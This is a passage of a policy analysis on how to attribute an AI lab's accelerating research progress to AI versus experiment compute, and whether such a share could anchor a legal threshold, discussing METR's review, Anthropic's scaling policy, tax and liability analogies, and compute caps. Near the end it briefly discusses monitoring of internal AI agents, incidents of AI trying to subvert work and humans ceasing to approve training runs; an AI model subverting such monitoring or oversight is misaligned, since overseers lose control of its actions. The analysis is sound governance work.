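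Stronger complementarity lowers AI's share. When researchers can do little without more experiments, AI achieves less by itself, and the lab has a better reason to pay for expensive compute. Tadepalli finds that AI's share would then stay below 75 percent even if the marginal cost quadrupled with every doubling. Greenblatt's formula would give 85 percent in that case.

The running example has constant returns to scale, so if the unit price of compute stays the same, the lab should again raise compute in step with labour. If AI multiplies labour by 2.5, growth rises to 1.43 with the old amount of compute and to 2.5 with the new amount. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 39 percent of the increase if we add it first and 61 percent if we add it last, compared with 50 percent in either order under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights. With strong complements, the order therefore matters even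 on a logarithmic scale, so Tadepalli's split loses the advantage that made it look simple.

### Facts about compute and the choice of accounting

METR and Tadepalli could both be right. Suppose AI led Anthropic to raise experiment compute in step with labour. If we count all the acceleration that would have been missing without AI, including the part from the added compute, AI's share is 80 percent. If we count only AI's effect on labour, its share is 44 percent, and the other 36 percentage points belong to compute. Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR counted the first way, on the grounds that the added compute became valuable only once AI arrived.

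In at least some cases, the two figures can't both be right. The table keeps Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that AI and any additional experiment compute together explain 80 percent of the acceleration.

| What happened to experiment compute | AI's share, including compute it induced | AI's share, excluding that compute |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed on its earlier path | 80% | 80% |
| It rose in step with labour because of AI | 80% | 44% |
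| It rose in step with labour for other reasons | 44% | 44% |

The rows differ in what happened at Anthropic, and the columns differ only in what we count as AI's contribution. Tadepalli's 44 percent is too low in every column of the first row, and METR's 80 percent is too high in every column of the third. The third row might apply if Anthropic raised more money and would have bought the same chips without any help from AI. The second row is the only one where the two estimates differ purely because of how we count AI's contribution.

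Public figures don't show which row is closest to the truth. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. That total could easily include a large increase in experiment compute, but it also covers training and serving customers.

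Tadepalli's argument depends on how far experiment compute rose above its earlier trend, not just on how fast it grew. Because new ideas get harder to find, a lab needs growing inputs just to maintain its pace. If experiments always took the same share of a budget that quadrupled every year, experiment compute would have grown about as fast before October 2025 as afterwards. That growth could help explain why progress continued, but not why it accelerated.

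Anthropic could supply that number. In September, it published a snapshot of how it allocates compute, along with measures of AI's role in research. A series of such figures would show whether the first row is right if it started before the acceleration and separated compute for experiments from compute for training and for running AI agents. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic ended that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

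Choosing between the second and third rows is harder because it requires knowing what Anthropic would have bought without AI. Budget requests might help if they show that managers asked for chips because researchers had started designing more experiments than they could run. But those managers may have expected to expand anyway. Even complete records would not determine whether compute bought because of AI should count towards AI's share.

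Tadepalli thinks his result strengthens the case for a limit on experiment compute, which the AI Futures Project has proposed. Such a limit could be effective whether we credit the progress from compute to the chips or to the AI that led the company to buy them. In either case, halving experiment compute in Greenblatt's formula while labour stays the same reduces software progress by 27 percent.

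## What a legal threshold would demand of a split

Researchers can leave open whether AI accounts for 44 or 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If a law applied once that share reached 50 percent, the company, the regulator and perhaps a court would each have to calculate the share and reach the same conclusion about whether the law applied. The method would therefore have to meet conditions that matter much less in a research debate.

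### Five demands

A legal threshold should give the same result whichever expert does the calculation, so that two companies in the same position are treated the same. This is hard to achieve even with unusual access to the evidence. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much other non-public data, yet could say only that it was "plausible" that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold.

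AI's share should also stay the same however a company lists the inputs. Companies keep their own accounts, so if listing chips and electricity separately changed that share, they would soon choose whichever listing favored them.

A regulator and a company must both be able to calculate the share from existing records that a third party can check, because the regulator has to prove a breach and the company has to prove compliance. An expert's opinion about how fast the lab would have grown without AI is weak evidence of either.

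A company must be able to predict whether it will cross the threshold before it acts. It might decide in January to buy chips or to give its researchers a new model, but nobody can measure the resulting gain until much later. If the company learns only in December that it has crossed the threshold, the rule could not have guided its decision.

Finally, the measure should rise and fall with the danger the rule is meant to limit. Otherwise, a company could comply by becoming more dangerous. METR's review shows that crossing a threshold does not always mean the danger is high, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

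*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) compares possible metrics for AI regulation on a similar list of features. It rates training compute high for ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention and external verification. Training compute is also the only one of the metrics that a company can know before development begins, but its correlation with risk is only medium. Effective compute, which also accounts for better methods, tracks risk somewhat more closely but is harder to measure and easier to manipulate. AI's share of a gain would probably score lower than either on the practical features, because calculating it requires measuring progress and then estimating what caused it.

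The demands also conflict. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a researcher from a survey of 25 who warned, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Most of the group took the danger seriously, with 14 of the 25 ranking automated AI research as a serious or primary risk.

### How four measures perform

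The table shows test results for four measures on the running example, except where it gives figures for Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). The last row compares the lab before and after it raises its compute from 2 to 8.

| Demand | Adding inputs in order | Removal measure | Shapley value | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinate answer | No: 35% with AI first, 85% with AI last | Only if the law names a replacement: 85% of the gain with none, 24% with an older model | Yes, once the law fixes the inputs, the baseline and the scale: 60% | Only if σ is 1; here it is 49% or 75%, depending on the order |
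| Stable when relisted | Yes, if AI always comes first or always last | Yes for compute; no for AI, because each of two interchangeable assistants counts as zero | No: 60%, 52% or 48%, depending on how many parts of compute appear | Yes, if σ is 1 |
| Existing records | No: nobody observes growth with only one input changed | Partly: one unobserved case, and σ hardly affects the result | No: two unobserved cases with two inputs, 14 with four | Partly: spending gives a rough idea of the exponents |
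| Predictable | No: the share depends on later changes in compute | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Partly: AI's own multiple is predictable if σ is 1, but its share is not |
| In step with danger | No: with AI first, the share falls from 35% to 11% while growth rises | Partly: the loss rises with growth, but falls if staff duplicate the AI's work | No: falls from 60% to 50% while growth rises | No: under Cobb-Douglas, falls from 75% to 50% while growth rises |

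A legislature could fix some of these failures by law, but that would not make a share rise and fall with the danger. It could require everyone to add AI last, or name the older model that a regulator must use for comparison. For the logarithmic share, the law would have to assume that σ is 1, even though estimates run from about 0 to more than 2.

### Complying by buying chips

A law might cap AI's Shapley share at 50 percent of a lab's gain. The lab in the running example, at 60 percent, would be over the cap. It could comply by using less AI. If AI only doubled research labour, labour and compute would both have doubled, so each would get half the credit, and growth would fall from 3.2 to 2.

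Buying compute would also bring the lab within the cap. If it raises compute from 2 to 8, growth rises to 8 and the total gain to 7. AI adds 0.78 when it comes first and 8 − 1.78 = 6.22 when it comes last. The average is 3.5, half of the gain, so the lab complies while using as much AI as before and growing two and a half times as fast. A lab that could afford the chips would have good reason to prefer this to giving up AI.

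An even easier way to comply is to list chips, electricity and network as separate inputs, which lowers the share to 48 percent. A regulator could prevent this by setting the list of inputs, but the lab could still comply by buying chips.

A law could remove the incentive to dilute AI's contribution by capping the amount of growth a lab would lose if it gave up AI, instead of capping AI's share. But the same purchase of compute raises that loss from 1.87 to 6.22, although the lab uses no more AI than before. With a cap of 2, the lab would be in breach after adding less than 7 percent to its compute.

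Whether this result is perverse depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to limit speed, it at least makes some sense that the lab stopped complying, because growth did rise. But the lab could comply again by selling chips and keeping all its AI, so a cap on growth would be a simpler way to limit speed. If the law is meant to keep people in control, the result makes no sense, because the same agents do the same work under the same supervision.

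The loss can also fall while AI use stays the same. Suppose agents supply 7 of the lab's 8 units of research labour, and the lab hires people who supply another 7. With compute at 2, growth rises from 3.2 to 3.53. Removing the agents would now reduce it only to 3.2, so the loss drops from 1.87 to 0.33. This wouldn't help a regulator worried about speed, but one worried about control might welcome it, because the lab could switch off its agents and lose little growth.

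### Waiting until every order agrees

The best fix is a rule that applies only when AI's share is above the threshold in every order of adding the inputs. The lab in the running example would then be over a 30 percent threshold and under a 90 percent threshold, but its status under a 50 percent threshold would be undecided.

This way, the regulator doesn't have to defend one order against the other, and the lab can't change the result by dividing its compute into more parts. The range stays at 35 to 85 percent even if chips, electricity and network are listed separately. Kwa reasons similarly about Anthropic's researchers. The exact productivity gain depends on the economic model, but it is above twofold in every model he tries. If his assumption about the value of AI-written code holds, a regulator using a twofold threshold would not have to choose between the models.

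The rule still needs a default for undecided cases. With two complementary inputs, a legislature that sets this default by assigning the burden of proof also chooses the order in which the inputs are added, even if it had refused to choose one. If undecided labs are exempt, the rule applies only when AI's lowest share, which is its share when added first, is above the threshold. If they are covered, the test uses AI's highest share, when it is added last.

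The undecided band can also be very wide. It covers 50 percentage points in the running example, and the estimates for Anthropic ranged from 24 to 80 percent, so a 50 percent threshold would be undecided in both cases. Uncertainty about σ widens the band further. If σ is below about 0.43, AI's share when added first falls below 30 percent, and even the 30 percent threshold becomes undecided. With fixed proportions, every case is undecided under the rule.

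The lab can again escape the 30 percent rule by adding compute, even though this makes it grow faster. Adding compute raises the total gain but leaves AI's solo effect at 0.78, which lowers the share AI gets when it is added first. Raising compute by 16 percent, from 2 to 2.32, brings that share just below 30 percent.

A regulator could narrow the band by measuring over shorter periods, since the order matters little for small changes. If labour and compute grow at constant rates through the year, AI's share of the gain is 72 to 76 percent in the first month and 42 to 46 percent in the last. A 50 percent rule would clearly apply in the first month and clearly not apply in the last, even though the lab is then growing almost three times as fast. AI's share falls because research labour becomes plentiful and compute becomes the main constraint.

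### Records that could feed a calculation

Any of these calculations needs figures for growth, research labour and experiment compute at both dates, and some idea of how labour and compute combine. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation, several of which could provide some of this information.

Compute is the most promising basis for a legal threshold. Chan and colleagues suggest recording how much compute goes to pretraining, later training, evaluation, experiments, internal AI agents and outside customers. They think this is fairly feasible because companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan training runs, although someone would have to classify each job. Because the figures are highly sensitive commercially, they recommend reporting them confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect companies' secrets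 but could not show whether any one company had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has published a first set of such measures. Its compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6 percent of AI research compute went to safety that week, according to 杨 in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The figure for AI-led research was about 12 percent. The calculation needs the amount of compute that went to experiments, which neither figure shows.

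Research labour is harder to measure. Companies know how many researchers they employ, but not how much AI multiplies their work. Anthropic's automation index is the closest thing to a record of that effect. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 task nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (full autonomy).

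In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of the work while a person gave high-level instructions and supervised. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

These percentages don't determine the multiplier on research labour. Suppose they were shares of working time, and the work that Claude leads took people no time. If collaboration saves no time, people still spend 74 percent of their old hours, so the multiplier is 1/0.74 = 1.35. If collaboration makes the shared work three times as fast, the multiplier is about 3.2. With compute at 2, the growth that depends on AI is 0.28 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, about four times as much, although the index is the same.

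Surveys might fill the gap, but they have done badly so far. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a wider METR survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest rise in the value of their work of any group studied. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If knowing about past errors can change people's answers, the threat of regulation can probably change them too.

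If labour and compute combine as in Cobb-Douglas, an efficient lab's spending shares give the exponents. Chan and colleagues propose reporting compute as a percentage of all research spending. This is straightforward accounting, but the exponents depend on how the lab classifies its agents. A lab might spend 45 percent of its budget on staff, 35 percent on experiments and 20 percent on agents. Labour's exponent would be 0.45 if agents count as compute and 0.65 if they count as labour. If labour rises eightfold and compute doubles, AI's logarithmic share is 71 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second.

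The yearly gain in compute efficiency is a natural record of growth. Chan and colleagues warn that this figure does not distinguish between better algorithms, better data and larger training runs.

Most of their metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so they are poor guides beforehand. Companies could define tasks differently or understate automation to avoid intervention. Outside auditors would help keep companies honest, but even METR, which saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, found much of it ambiguous.

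### Whether a rule needs a share at all

IFP, an American think tank, distinguishes two ways automated AI research could be dangerous. It could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare defences, or it could reduce human oversight. The two dangers require different measurements.

If the danger is the speed of AI progress, the cause of that speed hardly matters to the people preparing the defences. When a lab's growth rises to 3.2, they have the same time to prepare whether AI accounts for 35 or 85 percent of the rise. A rule could therefore limit growth regardless of its cause.

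Speed is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's index puts the 2024 acceleration at 90 percent, while METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete puts it at only 40 percent, and six months later. IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of larger models, in which case some of the jump may be temporary and later models might return to a slower pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But an attribution threshold would have all these problems too, because calculating a share of a gain requires measuring the gain.

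AI-driven growth might feed on itself, which is a good reason to care about what causes growth, but that doesn't make AI's share of *past* growth the right thing to measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models progress as self-amplifying when the improvement that AI passes on to its successors outweighs the rising difficulty of research. In that model, progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and progress that has just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary acceleration.

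*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a similar condition, in which Anthropic's acceleration would sustain itself if moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by more than 15 percent. A rough calculation from the past two years of progress suggests that the actual effect is smaller. This test measures how much the next improvement in AI would add to research, so it doesn't require dividing up last year's gain.

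AI's share of past growth and the forward-looking test can rank labs in opposite orders. Suppose the next model doubles research labour from 8 to 16. In the lab with compute of 2, growth rises from 3.2 to 3.56, or 11 percent. In the lab with compute of 8, it rises from 8 to 10.67, or 33 percent. Only the second lab exceeds a 15 percent threshold, yet AI's Shapley share of past growth is 60 percent in the first lab and 50 percent in the second. A regulator who used the share as a warning of self-amplifying growth would watch the wrong lab. The forward-looking test still requires an estimate of the next model's effect, but a company could get one from an experiment before giving the model to all its researchers.

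A limit on pretraining loss also avoids the need to attribute gains. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under which each lab would stop at agreed limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. *Training Compute Thresholds* rated loss as hard to circumvent in 2024, but Kaplan now considers it easy to game and expects limits on it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

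A legal threshold meant to catch loss of control should not be based on growth. For example, a lab might have compute of 1 and research labour that AI has raised to 8, with people approving every training run. If the lab drops the approvals to save time, labour rises to 10, but growth rises only from 1.78 to 1.82 because the researchers still have to wait for their experiments. No split of that gain would show that people no longer decide what the lab trains.

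Chan and colleagues' metrics include more direct evidence of this, such as lists of what AI systems may do without approval, surveys of AI's role in major decisions, and counts of incidents in which AI tried to subvert the work. Anthropic already reports something similar. 杨 reports that about 30,000 agents were working there at once in August, and that monitoring blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion of their decisions. According to IT之家, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot, and written permissions may differ from practice. An inspector could test the monitor and compare the permissions with the logs, and would not need to estimate how fast the lab would have grown without AI.

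## Rules that stipulate a split or avoid one

Since April 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has contained a threshold that depends partly on whether AI caused a capability gain, and in November the company said it had met it. The policy doesn't specify how much of the gain AI must have caused. Tax and liability law do set shares for results that several causes jointly produce, while some proposals for governing AI don't require shares.

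### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. In one, the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has three conditions:

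- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to other factors such as more staff, more compute or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

A footnote defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a company normally triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency every year, so its effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow about 81-fold in a year. If compute only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, so making researchers twice as productive would be far from enough.

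The attribution condition is recent. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. That test concerned a model's capability, so it didn't require anyone to explain why the company was speeding up. But nobody can directly observe what a model could do for a whole field.

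Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test in April with one based on the pace of progress. Pace is easier to measure, but a company can also double it by buying chips or hiring people. The new version therefore needed a condition about causes, and it introduced the words "substantially attributable".

Version 3.1 compared the current pace only with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest pace the company actually sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must now be twice as fast as both.

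According to the changelog, people had asked about a case where progress is steady or slowing but would be much slower without AI. Anthropic decided this should not count, because whatever is slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI.

Suppose that in the running example, good ideas become scarce, so each step of research adds only 40 percent as much capability as before. With AI and the new compute, growth is then 1.28 times its original level instead of 3.2 times. Without AI, it would be 0.53 times. AI still multiplies growth by 2.4, which satisfies the comparison in version 3.1. But the lab fails the comparison added in version 3.4, because 1.28 is too low.

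Version 3.4 also raised the standard for the last condition. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely. Anthropic wrote that it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The first comparison is still ambiguous. The pace expected without AI could mean a continuation of the old trend, or the pace the company would have now with its present staff and chips but no AI. Suppose AI triples the example lab's research labour while compute doubles. Growth rises to 2.4, which is more than double the old pace of 1. But the new compute would have raised growth to 1.33 without AI, and 2.4 is only 1.8 times that. The lab therefore meets the first condition only if the baseline is the old trend.

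### A threshold met by forecast

The first public argument over version 3.4 was about pace. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered the company's models as of 15 July. The public version said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

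METR read both versions and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

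A difference of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these measurements. METR's later estimates, which also used newer models, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis method. Even without a dispute about causes, the strict threshold of two would have been hard to apply.

Anthropic also had to judge what had caused the acceleration. In August it was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up was not due to AI, but it thought its models had been a key factor in maintaining the faster pace. The cause can therefore change while the pace stays the same. For example, a company might double its pace by hiring, then come to depend on AI to maintain it as good ideas become harder to find.

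Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, in documents filed for its planned share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it amended the filing to add that this had already occurred and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra concluded from METR's main assessment, published on 5 November, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain.

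A day later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not anything it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that this is consistent with the statement about Mythos 5.2, because that statement concerned a single model and the announcement concerned where the company's research was heading.

The word "expect" in the policy lets a company act on a forecast. This is useful because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished, and the resulting models may be working on their successors. A company that waits for proof would add its safeguards too late. A forecast also lets the company prepare before it crosses the threshold, as a good legal threshold should allow.

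But outsiders can't check this forecast. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts for future models. This secrecy may not matter much for a voluntary declaration that places more duties on the company making it, but it would matter a great deal if a company used a secret forecast to show that it had *not* met a legal threshold.

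### What "plausibly attributable" settles

Cotra shortens the second condition to "plausibly attributable." In the full wording, "plausible" sets how sure Anthropic must be about the cause and "substantially" sets how large AI's part must be, but neither gives a number.

Together they settle most cases where the methods of attribution disagree. In the running example, AI's possible shares of 35 and 85 percent both seem substantial. At Anthropic, METR's guess of about 80 percent and Tadepalli's reply of 44 percent would probably both qualify too. Because the standard of proof is low, a company also can't avoid the threshold just by showing that another explanation is possible.

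The condition still excludes some cases. A lab that doubled its pace by buying chips, while its AI wrote only dashboards and throwaway scripts, would not meet it. Epoch AI's 2024 acceleration would also be hard to fit under the condition, because it began before AI wrote much of the code.

Other cases require judgement. Under one plausible weighting of labour and compute, Tadepalli's method attributes only 24 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is substantial. They could also disagree about whether a one-in-five chance makes an explanation plausible.

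Induced compute, meaning chips that a company bought because of AI, causes a deeper problem. The policy lists compute among the "other factors", which suggests that progress from extra chips does not count towards AI, but it doesn't address induced compute. The vague wording doesn't settle the question but makes it less important, because AI's part may be substantial either way.

The second condition can also be met without the third. AI may have caused much of last year's gain, but if it is about to run short of compute, further acceleration is unlikely and the company does not meet the threshold. That result is sensible because Anthropic wants to detect self-amplifying progress, but it means that attribution matters less than the wording suggests.

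Anthropic makes these judgements itself. The threshold is met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. Meeting the threshold also has milder consequences than a ban would. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for threats in the logs, do ambitious security research, and improve its tests of alignment and safeguards. If a risk report covers models past the threshold and has significant redactions, Anthropic must show each section to at least one outside reviewer, removing only what it must for legal reasons.

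Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop training. The policy commits the company to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a similarly capable model. In other cases, the company would "strongly consider" pausing.

Vague wording is tolerable in such a rule. If Anthropic declares the threshold met by mistake, it spends money on precautions it would probably need soon anyway. The same words would be much harder to defend in a law that banned further training, because a company could lose the right to operate over a cause that was merely plausible. A legislature could instead require AI to be the main cause, but then it would matter whether AI's share was 44 or 80 percent.

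### Dividing the profit of a single business

US states face a similar problem when they tax a company that makes goods in one state and sells them in another. The company needs both its factory and its sales staff to earn a profit, so the profit has no natural division between the two states. Yet each state may tax only its part.

The traditional solution is a formula that averages a state's percentages of the company's property, payroll and sales, and lets the state tax that percentage of the profit. If the state with the factory has 80 percent of the property, 70 percent of the payroll and 15 percent of the sales, it taxes (80 + 70 + 15)/3 = 55 percent of the profit. A second state, with everything else, taxes the remaining 45 percent.

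The shares add up to 100 percent only if both states use the same formula. If the second state counts sales alone, it taxes 85 percent of the profit, and the two states together tax 140 percent. If instead the factory state counts sales alone and the second state uses all three factors, together they tax only 60 percent.

The US Supreme Court considered such a mismatch in *Moorman Manufacturing Co. v. Bair* (1978). Moorman made animal feed in Illinois and sold about a fifth of it in Iowa. Iowa used sales alone, while Illinois used all three factors. Moorman argued that Iowa was taxing profit earned in Illinois, but the Court upheld Iowa's formula. It found no proof in the record that the two states had taxed the same profit, and it reasoned that even if they had, Iowa's formula was not necessarily the cause. It left it to Congress to choose a uniform national rule.

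*Container Corp. of America v. Franchise Tax Board* (1983) extended this reasoning to a multinational business. California had applied the three-factor formula to the combined income of a packaging company and its foreign subsidiaries. The company preferred separate accounts for each country. The Court compared dividing such income to "slicing a shadow" and accepted California's approach because separate accounts can miss "subtle and largely unquantifiable" transfers of value within a single business.

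The Court required that a formula tax no more than the whole profit in total if every state used it. The removal measure would fail an equivalent test, since its parts can add up to more than the gain. The formula's factors must also reflect how the business earns its income, and a company can challenge a grossly distorted result.

In *Container*, California's method assigned the state about 14 percent more income than the company's own method did. The Court contrasted this with a 1931 case in which it struck down a tax over a difference of more than 250 percent. METR's figure for AI's share at Anthropic is 82 percent higher than Tadepalli's, so this difference falls between those in the two cases.

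States can calculate these shares because property, payroll and sales appear in ordinary accounts. Nobody has to estimate what the company would have earned without its factory. A regulator could create a similar formula for AI, perhaps by averaging AI's share of research spending and its share of completed research tasks. The result would be easy to check, but it would measure how much AI a lab uses, which can differ greatly from how much AI adds to its growth.

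Companies also respond to the formula. Hiring in a state that counts payroll raises a company's tax bill, and many states have moved to counting only sales, partly to attract employers. If a formula set AI's share by spending, a lab could lower that share by hiring more people or negotiating a discount on its AI services.

### Sharing liability by the Shapley value

Courts also divide a joint product when several people cause one injury. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) proposes using the Shapley value for this, especially when wrongful acts follow one another. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and causes $60,000 of harm. A doctor then treats the injury negligently and causes another $40,000 of harm, which could not have happened without the accident.

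If we add the driver first, he is responsible for $60,000 and the doctor for $40,000. If we add the doctor first, her mistake does no harm until there is a patient, so the driver is responsible for all $100,000. Averaged over the two orders, the driver is responsible for $80,000 and the doctor for $20,000. The additional $40,000 is an interaction term like the one in the running example, and the Shapley value divides it equally.

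An equal division may seem unfair if the doctor's mistake was much worse than the driver's, so Dehez and Ferey also consider weighted versions of the Shapley value. If a court judges the doctor three times as much at fault as the driver, it can assign her $30,000 of the additional harm and the driver $10,000. The driver then pays $70,000 in total.

This separates causation from fault. Facts about causation determine how much harm each act, or combination of acts, would have done, while the weights reflect a judgement about fault, which courts are used to making. A regulator might similarly want to give AI a larger weight when splitting a lab's gains, because AI-driven growth can feed on itself. That would be a policy choice about which growth to discourage rather than a finding about how much AI had contributed.

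### Conventions that divide and conventions that forbid

A convention for dividing a fixed sum is easier to defend because the sum is the same however we divide it. The pedestrian has lost $100,000 under any formula, and somebody has to bear that loss. If the court charges the driver $5,000 too much, the doctor pays $5,000 too little, but both acted wrongly and the victim still receives the same amount.

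When a rule divides a levy, small disagreements about the shares also have small effects. Suppose a government imposed a levy of $100 million on a lab's gain and divided the bill among the suppliers of AI and compute. Raising AI's share from 49 to 51 percent would add $2 million to the AI suppliers' bill and take the same amount off the compute suppliers' bill. Under a rule that bans further training once AI's share passes 50 percent, the same change could shut down a project worth billions, and no other party would gain what the lab lost.

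In the first case, the convention only determines who pays, but in the second it determines whether anyone has done wrong. The legislature could have chosen either order, so the lab could reasonably ask why a rule that averages the two should make its research illegal.

One reply is that statutes often draw conventional lines. The voting age is 18 in most countries, although people become competent to vote gradually. In most US states, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent commits an offence even if they drive well. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. Legislatures choose such lines because case-by-case judgement would be slower and less predictable.

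This reply is correct but incomplete. It is not enough to object that a line is conventional. A legislature could require AI to be added last, name the inputs and set the limit at 50 percent. Companies would then at least know which calculation applied to them, and the *Moorman* decision shows that courts can accept a formula that is one of several reasonable choices.

But the conventions in these examples only set the threshold. People can measure age, blood alcohol and training compute without first agreeing on how to divide credit, and these quantities are roughly related to what the law is meant to address. Another drink never lowers a driver's blood alcohol, whereas a lab can lower AI's Shapley share by buying chips that speed up its progress. A stipulated share would give lawyers a definite answer, but it wouldn't make that answer a better guide to danger.

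Letting companies challenge the result would help less here than it does in tax law. A business can use its books to show that a formula grossly distorted its profit, and an AI developer can argue that a model above the EU's threshold lacks the capabilities the law presumes. But a lab disputing a stipulated share of a capability gain would have to show the true share, and no single true share exists when the inputs are complements.

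### A treaty that limits training and research

Some proposals restrict inputs or activities directly, so nobody has to decide what caused a gain. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, published it in 2025.

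The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a stricter limit of 10<sup>23</sup>. To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips and require large groups of them to operate in monitored facilities. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 20 times the main limit.

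A limit on training compute weakens as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, as in Anthropic's footnote, after three years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A developer could then train a model like GPT-4 without breaking the limit. This is one reason the draft also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient or help developers evade verification.

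The ban would apply whether people or AI did the research, so inspectors wouldn't have to estimate AI's share. They would still have to distinguish forbidden from permitted research. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train might do the same for a more dangerous model, and a small team could study such a method without much equipment.

The treaty avoids attribution, but it has major drawbacks. Developers could not train new models anywhere near the size of today's largest, even if people did all the research and kept complete control. Governments would need to monitor scientific work as well as chips, and the treaty would be much weaker if an important country did not join. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they think a mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or further away would find them hard to justify.

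### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed caps on both research compute and training compute. A cap on training compute alone would let a lab use its spare chips to run more experiments and improve its methods. Capping research compute as well would limit those experiments, but people and AI could still do whatever research they can with the chips allowed.

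A regulator could apply such a cap without knowing the elasticity σ, but σ largely determines how well it would work. The table shows growth in the running example if a regulator holds compute at 1 while AI keeps increasing research labour, compared with growth under Cobb-Douglas.

| Research labour | Growth if σ is 0.5 | Growth if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 2.83 |
| 64 | 1.97 | 8 |
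| Unlimited | 2 | No limit |

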